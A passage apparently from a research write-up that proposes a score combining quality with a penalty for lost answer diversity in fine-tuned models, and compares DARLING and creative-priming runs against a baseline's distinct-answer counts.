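where D is the run's diversity, D₀ is the starting model's and w sets the size of the penalty. A run that adds gibberish to its good answers gains nothing from the added variety and loses quality.

In the creative priming experiment, this score would rank the methods very differently from the number of distinct answers that passed the filter. If D is the number of distinct answers, every trained model has more than the starting model's 18.1, so none is penalized and the score depends only on quality. DARLING without deviation, which had the fewest answers that passed, comes first with 93.6. Creative priming with deviation, which gave the most answers that were both good and new, comes second to last with 85.7. DARLING would be a reasonable choice for a developer worried only about collapse, and creative priming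 would suit one who wants ideas that the starting model wouldn't offer.

D should count only acceptable answers here too, because otherwise a run could replace ten good answers with ten bad ones and the score wouldn't penalize the lost variety. The score is also less informative when the starting model has little variety to lose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave only 2.8 distinct answers in 64 attempts, so a model could keep all of that variety and still repeat itself constantly.
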